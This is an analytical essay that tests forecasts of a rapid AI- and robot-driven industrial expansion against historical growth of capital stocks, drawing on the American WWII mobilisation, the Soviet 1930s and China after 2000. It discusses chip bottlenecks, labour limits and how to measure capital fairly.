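Forethought expects existing capital to speed up the first doublings of the robot population. Robot makers could take over plants that now make other things, and people would help with the work that robots still did badly. By the time the robot economy needed to build new factories, better technology would have made them cheaper. This seems right for robots, because they would use a small share of existing industry. It is compatible with Binder's finding that reuse hardly speeds up the growth of electricity generation, since a converted plant can make robots without adding generating capacity.

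Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar also think AI could increase physical output about tenfold before robots replace people. They estimate that AI systems could raise output about twofold by directing workers through phones or other sensors, about threefold by improving the organisation of firms, and about twofold by freeing office workers for manual jobs. If anything like this happened, the transition would start from a much larger economy than Binder assumes.

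A tenfold gain looks too high, because factories would soon run short of machines and materials. Doubling the number of manual workers doesn't double output when the machines are already busy. The evidence on management also points to a smaller gain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile for productivity produce about 50 per cent more from the same inputs than average plants. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity to things that AI could plausibly improve, such as management. The American war economy is another reason for doubt, because individual aircraft plants made large gains while productivity across manufacturing probably fell or stood still.

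### Could advanced chips hold back the first doublings?

Robots need computing power, and advanced chips come from an unusually specialised industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries in the chip supply chain. A reader of Binder's series suggested that doubling the output of the best chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year.

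Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip plants. Steady-growth arithmetic supports this. If the economy grows at 0.6 a year and a chip plant takes two years to start work, builders must begin 3.3 times as much chip capacity each year as enters service. That would be expensive for the chip industry, but the economy could afford it because data centres are a small share of output.

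The reader answered that the outcome depends on whether more spending can speed up such a complex industry, and suggested that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings. Another reader thought that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up than those that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest patterns. Binder conceded not having investigated the question in detail, and noted that a chip bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in the model, which treats the most advanced chip plants as ordinary members of that industry. This limitation matters most for the transition, because extra plants started today can't supply chips next year.

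The number of chips required depends heavily on how much computing each robot needs. In the central estimates of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one server with eight AI chips could run about 32 robots, so ten million robots would need some 310,000 servers, or 2.5 million chips. The servers would cost about $130 billion with their buildings and power supply, compared with $300 billion for the robot bodies. But if each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would cost $13 trillion, and chip supply would clearly limit the number of robots. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the early doublings than to set the long-run growth rate, but nobody has yet modelled the chip industry's expansion in enough detail to be sure.

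Long queues for other equipment raise a similar difficulty. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts only the three months in its calculation of long-run growth, because a growing economy could build enough transformer plants to clear the queue. That is reasonable for steady growth, but during the transition those plants don't yet exist, and an average for the whole electrical industry can miss a shortage of one essential product.

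### Slower estimates

Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives an estimate of 10 to 20 years for going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. The estimate is based partly on self-driving taxis. Waymo has working technology but still needs years to expand, because it has to build factories and get regulatory approval.

The lower end of this range is closer to the faster forecasts than it first appears. Denain and Rivière think robot output could plausibly reach 5 million to 10 million a year three years after the surge in demand. If it then doubled every year, the world would have 100 million robots six or seven years after the surge and a billion after nine or ten. The process would take 20 years only if expansion were much slower or if the first prototype took a long time to become useful enough to create the demand.

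The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth much more slowly. In their model, the acceleration adds only 4 per cent to output by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060, because the tasks people still perform, which they call weak links, limit what the automated tasks can produce. Their result mainly concerns the period before full automation, whereas Binder's transition begins after it. Both could be right, with decades of modest acceleration before a rapid expansion of industry. The slow period would be shorter if, as Binder expects, workers freed from automated tasks moved to the remaining ones.

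## What a like-for-like comparison requires

No country in these wars came close to doubling its productive capital, even when its arms output doubled every few months. The table shows where the growth came from in the main cases and what ended or slowed it.

| Case | What grew, and by how much | Main source | Supplied from outside | What ended or slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, 1940–43 | Yearly output, 89-fold | New assembly plants, converted suppliers | Machine tools, steel, public money | The army needed fewer tanks |
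| American military aircraft, 1939–44 | Yearly output, 46-fold | New plants | Machine tools, aluminium, engines from carmakers | Lower losses and smaller orders |
| American synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | Yearly output, 90-fold | New plants | Boilers, pumps, steel, alcohol, refinery by-products | It had replaced most natural rubber |
| American machine tools, 1939–43 | Yearly shipments, 6-fold | More workers, longer hours | Castings, motors, bearings | Factories had most of the tools they needed |
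| All American munitions, 1941–44 | Yearly output, 7.2-fold | A larger share of the economy, more workers, fuller use of plant | Little | Too few workers, then falling demand |
| Soviet arms, 1940–44 | Yearly output, 5-fold | A larger share of the economy, longer hours, mass production | Allied aid | Too little metal, power and labour |
| Russian tanks, 2022–24 | Yearly deliveries, to about 1,500 | Repair of stored tanks | Soviet-built hulls | The usable stock ran down |
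| American and European shells, 2022–25 | Yearly output, 4.4-fold | New lines, unused capacity | Presses, explosives, cotton linters | Failed lines, scarce explosives |
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2022–25 | Yearly output, at least 600-fold | Hand assembly | Motors, batteries, chips and cameras, mostly from China | Too little money for orders |

The fastest growth came in narrow industries that bought nearly all their inputs, especially Ukraine's drone workshops and America's synthetic rubber plants. American munitions production as a whole grew far more slowly, although it could draw on a large civilian economy.

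### Conditions of a fair comparison

A fair comparison has to measure the stock of capital, because output can rise while capital falls, as happened in the Soviet Union during the war. Even within one industry, measured output growth depends on the measure used. American aircraft output grew 46-fold by number and 64-fold by weight, but only 28-fold in the Federal Reserve index that *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reproduces. The comparison also has to adjust for inflation. American Heritage describes the United States as building a war economy on top of its civilian one and cites a 125 per cent rise in gross national product between 1940 and 1944. Much of that was inflation, since real output rose by only 52 per cent from 1939 to 1944.

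The boundary must include everything that reproduction needs, including mines, power stations, toolmakers and builders. Ukraine's drone surge looks far smaller once the boundary includes the foreign makers of motors, batteries and cameras. A boundary drawn at national borders can also leave out wartime aid. The historian Christopher Tassava puts American Lend-Lease deliveries at $9.5 billion to the Soviet Union and $13.8 billion to Britain, so neither country achieved its wartime growth entirely on its own.

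A national count of capital automatically excludes the effect of conversion, because a plant that changes products is still one plant, but a count of output does not. In 1939 the American car industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel and 80 per cent of its rubber, according to *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018). Halting car production released all of this for other uses, but the country could do that only once. Stock drawdown needs a separate correction. Counting deliveries of Russia's repaired tanks without accounting for the fall in depot stocks would make them look like a manufacturing boom.

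Both sides of the comparison should also assume the same working hours. American war plants got part of their extra output by running longer hours, without adding machines. Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes plants staffed around the clock, which is well beyond the hours that even a busy wartime aircraft plant ran. A comparison of the calculation with ordinary economic growth should use the slower rate for present working hours.

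Wear matters because new plants are easier to notice than old ones wearing out. If we counted only the new American war plants and ignored the decline in private capital, the growth of capital from 1941 to 1944 would look almost twice as large as it was.

Because plants take time to build, capital can look productive before it is. The new shell plant in Mesquite, for example, enlarged the capital stock without yet adding to output. In a slow-growing economy, such a delay adds little to a plant's cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that if money costs 5 per cent a year, a two-year wait adds about 10 per cent. But if the rest of the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, it becomes almost five times as large during that wait.

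Finally, the growth has to last for several doublings, because a single doubling doesn't show whether later ones will take more or less time. Denain and Rivière conclude from their cases that production can keep growing at an accelerated rate for years while demand lasts. But surges tend to slow, as American aircraft output did, when an industry runs out of plants to convert or outgrows its suppliers. In Binder's model of the transition to an automated economy, the doublings get shorter because each one leaves the economy with more of the industries that make capital.

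### How much of the arms growth came from capital

A larger stock of capital accounts for about 5 per cent of the growth in American arms output between 1941 and 1944, using the identity Q = K × s × u × a. Munitions output, Q, rose 7.2-fold, and the natural logarithm of 7.2 is about 1.98. Business capital, K, including government plants, rose from $202 billion to $224 billion at 1958 prices, a factor of 1.11, whose logarithm is 0.10. Capital's share of the growth is 0.10 divided by 1.98.

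Nobody counted how much of the country's capital was making arms, so the share s has to be estimated from a proxy. This could be the war's share of national output, which rose from 9 to 40 per cent, or the share of the labour force in defence work, including soldiers. In a table published by the Independent Institute, the labour share is 8.5 per cent in fiscal 1941, 25.7 per cent in fiscal 1942 and 40.3 per cent in fiscal 1944. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the share was roughly 17 per cent in calendar 1941 and 40 per cent in 1944.

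| Term | Rise, using the war's share of output | Part of the logarithmic growth | Rise, using the defence share of the labour force | Part of the logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, K | 1.1-fold | 5% | 1.1-fold | 5% |
| Share making arms, s | 4.4-fold | 75% | 2.3-fold | 43% |
| Utilisation and output per unit of capital in use, u × a | 1.5-fold | 19% | 2.8-fold | 52% |

(The percentages are rounded.)

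The output share seems the better stand-in. A 2.8-fold rise in u × a is hard to believe when even the metal-products plants did not quite double their utilisation from its prewar level, and productivity in manufacturing as a whole probably didn't rise. The defence share of the labour force was already high in 1941 partly because it included 1.6 million people in the armed forces (Field's figure) and workers in plants that had yet to deliver much. Capital's part is 5 per cent with either share, so the choice affects only the other terms.

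That figure is uncertain too. Deducting $10 billion for the hard use of machines would reduce it to about 3 per cent. It would be about 10 per cent if the new equipment was so much more useful than the old that the services of capital grew twice as fast as its value, and about 7 per cent if the War Production Board overstated the rise in munitions output by half. The earlier division of the dollar increase in war output, which used a different method, attributed about 9 per cent to new capital.

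Starting the comparison earlier would not attribute much more of the growth in output to capital. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, argues that putting unemployed resources to work was important in the defence build-up before Pearl Harbor but relatively unimportant once the country was fighting. Starting in 1940 would therefore attribute a larger share of the growth to utilisation. Business capital grew by 16 per cent from 1940 to 1944, while arms output grew from very little.

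Measuring capital in a narrower part of the economy changes the result far more than any of these corrections. Manufacturing capital grew by 27 to 39 per cent between 1941 and 1944, which would account for 12 to 17 per cent of the logarithmic growth in munitions. For aircraft alone, the 13-fold rise in floor space accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in the number of planes. These figures can all be right, because the aircraft industry expanded its plant mostly by taking a larger share of the nation's capital. Measuring how fast an economy reproduces itself therefore requires the national figure.

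New plants still mattered to the war, mostly because they raised s. The total capital stock grew little, but its use changed a great deal.

### Errors in both directions

Munitions output doubled every 13 months, while business capital was growing at a rate that would double it in 20 years. Using munitions growth as the rate at which capital reproduces itself would therefore overstate that rate by a factor of about 19. A small starting base exaggerates growth even more for single products, such as American tanks.

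But 20 years is also a poor estimate of how fast the United States could have reproduced its capital, because the country was directing its effort at the war instead. Prices roughly doubled between 1939 and 1958, so American war output in 1944 was worth very roughly $110 billion at 1958 prices, or half the stock of business capital. If a quarter of that output had gone into new plant, it would have added about 12 per cent to the stock each year, on top of the actual growth of 3 or 4 per cent, and the stock would have doubled in about five years. The figure of a quarter is arbitrary, and much of the war effort was soldiers' work that could not have been turned into steel mills. Even so, the capital stock could evidently have grown much faster than it did.

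Weapons did not add to the economy's productive capacity after the war. Field, quoted by Conversable Economist, describes aircraft that went straight from the factory to Arizona, where workers took them apart. Shipbreakers recycled Liberty ships for their steel. Federal disposal agencies' surplus inventories grew from about $2 billion in early 1945 to $14.4 billion by the middle of 1946. In a self-reproducing economy, the equivalent output would have been lathes, power stations and furnaces, which would have been used to make more of the same.

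A shortage of labour also held back growth, because the armed forces took millions of people just as new factories needed staff. The end of the war then removed the reason to expand. Neither limit would apply in the same way to an economy whose factories made their own workforce and whose owners still wanted more capital, though the owners might not want more for long.

### Longer hours and the growth rate

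Longer hours raise a war economy's output only once. If plants run a quarter more hours, annual arms output rises by a quarter and then stays at that level, because the additional tanks go to the front and next year's production starts with the same machines.

In an economy that makes its own capital, the additional output is more machines. Let b be the new capital that each unit of capital makes in a year at normal hours, u the hours it runs relative to normal, and δ the part that wears out each year. The growth rate is then

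g = b × u − δ

and a rise in u raises g itself for as long as the longer hours continue. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, merely ending idleness during the hours that factories already staff raises the growth rate with free labour from 0.61 a year to 0.77. After five years, the economy with the busier machines would be 2.2 times as large as the other, and after ten years five times as large.

A human economy can't run its plant on extra shifts for long, because a second shift needs a second set of workers, and by 1944 the United States was running out of workers. The wartime rise in utilisation therefore shows roughly how much more existing plant can produce, but the effect of higher utilisation on growth depends on what the plant makes and who runs it.

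### Better benchmarks from peacetime

The fastest sustained growth of a national capital stock is a better comparison than a wartime surge because it measures the right quantity over the whole economy. China after 2000 is probably the best case among large countries. FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*, which republishes Penn World Table estimates, puts the stock at $15.5 trillion in 2000 and $50.1 trillion in 2010, at 2021 prices. The stock grew by 12.5 per cent a year, doubling every 5.9 years.

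The growth also lasted. China's capital stock was 32 times as large in 2019 as in 1985, which is five doublings in 34 years. Three successive doublings from 2000 took about 6, 5.6 and 7 years. By 2023 the stock was growing by 7.2 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in ten years.

The Soviet Union reached a somewhat lower rate in the 1930s. Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, reports that its capital grew by 9.0 per cent a year from 1928 to 1940, enough to double it in about eight years. Growth was slightly faster in the 1950s, at 9.5 per cent, but the country was then still replacing what the war had destroyed.

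| Stock of capital | Period | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| American business capital, including government plants | 1941–44 | 20 years |
| American manufacturing capital, including government plants | 1941–48 | 10 years |
| Soviet capital | 1928–40 | 8 years |
| American machine tools | 1940–45 | 7.2 years |
| Chinese capital | 2000–10 | 5.9 years |
| Automated economy, calculated for present hours with some output consumed | Steady growth | 3.0 years |

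The last row uses Binder's growth rate of 0.23 a year, which allows for robots and computers, more expensive ore and fuel, construction delays and consumption. It seems the fairest figure to compare with the historical ones, which come from economies where plants kept ordinary hours and people consumed much of what they made. At this rate, the calculated economy doubles its capital about twice as fast as China did, and about seven times as fast as the United States did during the war.

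Allen's account of the Soviet case comes close to a test of reinvestment. In the 1920s, 7 per cent of Soviet producer goods (machinery and construction) went back into the industries that made them, and by the mid-1930s the share was 23 per cent. In Allen's model of the economy, with the share at 23 per cent, capital outside agriculture rose from 136 billion rubles in 1928 to 344 billion in 1939, almost exactly the actual figure. With the share at 7 per cent and everything else unchanged, it reached only 201 billion. The larger share cut the time capital took to double in the model from about 20 years to 8.

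These results come from a simulation, so they depend on how well Allen's equations describe the economy. But they fit the theory closely, since the only difference between them is how much of the capital goods industry's output returned to it. In the model, forced collectivisation, which caused a famine that killed millions, contributed little to the growth. Without it, but with the same investment policy and production targets, capital in 1939 would still have been 318 billion rubles.

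### What the peacetime cases leave out

Human labour became a limit in both countries, but only late. The Soviet Union began with a large rural population that farms didn't fully employ. According to *Trends in Soviet Capital Formation*, the number of workers and employees rose from 11.6 million in 1928 to 31.2 million in 1940. That 2.7-fold rise almost matches the 2.8-fold rise in capital over the same years. There were enough people to run the new machines because peasants moved to the towns and because, according to Gur Ofer's *Economic Growth, Soviet*, low wages and official pressure brought most adults into paid work. China also moved a huge rural workforce into its new factories and cities.

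Once the Soviet Union ran out of spare workers, adding capital raised output less and less. Capital still grew by 7.9 per cent a year in the early 1970s, but national product grew by only 3.7 per cent. In the early 1980s the figures were 6.3 and 2.0 per cent. Some economists think the slowdown occurred because capital was a poor substitute for scarce labour, and if they are right, robots would remove the limit. Others blame weak incentives to innovate. Allen blames bad investment decisions after the surplus labour ran out, along with the diversion of research to the military. An automated economy could still have either of these problems.

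Neither country came close to reinvesting all its output. Soviet investment rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1928 to over 20 per cent in the mid-1930s, and people consumed much of the rest. As a rough calculation, if the Soviet economy invested 20 per cent of its output and 4 per cent of its capital wore out each year, it had to add new capital equal to 13 per cent of the stock to grow that stock by 9 per cent a year. Investing all its output would have added five times as much, or 65 per cent. After replacing worn-out capital, the stock would have grown by 61 per cent a year and doubled in about a year and a half. No human economy could do this, because people have to eat and the machines would have no operators. But the calculation suggests that Binder's results don't need factories far more productive than those of the 1930s.

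Outside supply and borrowed knowledge also helped. Ofer writes that the Soviet Union took much of its new technology from abroad in the 1930s. Allen thinks it could have made its own capital equipment without exporting wheat to buy machinery, which would mean fairly high closure. China bought advanced machines from abroad and exported a large part of its output. Both countries copied techniques that already existed elsewhere, whereas an economy at the technological frontier would have to keep using its existing methods or invent better ones.

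The Chinese estimates are also less exact than they appear in the table. Holz and Sun (2017), in *Physical Capital Estimates for China's Provinces, 1952-2015 and Beyond*, point out that official investment data don't separate housing from factories, so the stock includes much that isn't productive capital. Their estimates grow significantly faster when they add up the provinces than when they use national data. The estimates also depend on how old equipment is valued. A truck loses a fifth of its price in a year but carries the same load, so a measure of what capital can do may grow faster than its market value. For Shanghai, the two measures differed by 20 per cent after 30 years, too little to change the comparison with a war economy.

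### What wartime data can answer

Wars provide unusually good evidence of how soon a new product can be made in large numbers, because money and demand are seldom the main obstacles at the start. Ukrainian drone workshops could start within weeks, while Chrysler's tank plant and Ford's bomber plant took between two and three and a half years to reach peak output.

The change took about two years for the American economy as a whole. Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943, 23 months after Pearl Harbor. Much of the preparation had begun before the attack but had yielded little by then. The United States made over 300,000 aircraft during the war years, and only one in 12 was complete by Pearl Harbor, 19 months after Roosevelt asked for 50,000 a year.

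Better management might not have saved much of this time. Many histories credit the Controlled Materials Plan, a system of central allocation, with rescuing a badly run mobilisation. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, argue that the plan did too little and came too late to explain the mobilisation's success, and that the early delay in munitions may have been inevitable. If so, the war doesn't support the guess in *AI 2027* that superintelligent management would make a similar build-out five times faster. The delays might still shrink if robots could build and equip factories faster than people did.

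Wartime records also show how far governments can redirect an economy and what runs short when they do. A forecaster can use these records to estimate how many robots existing industry could make in the first few years, as Denain and Rivière do. They can also supply inputs for calculations of self-reproduction, such as realistic estimates of how long new plants take to reach full output.
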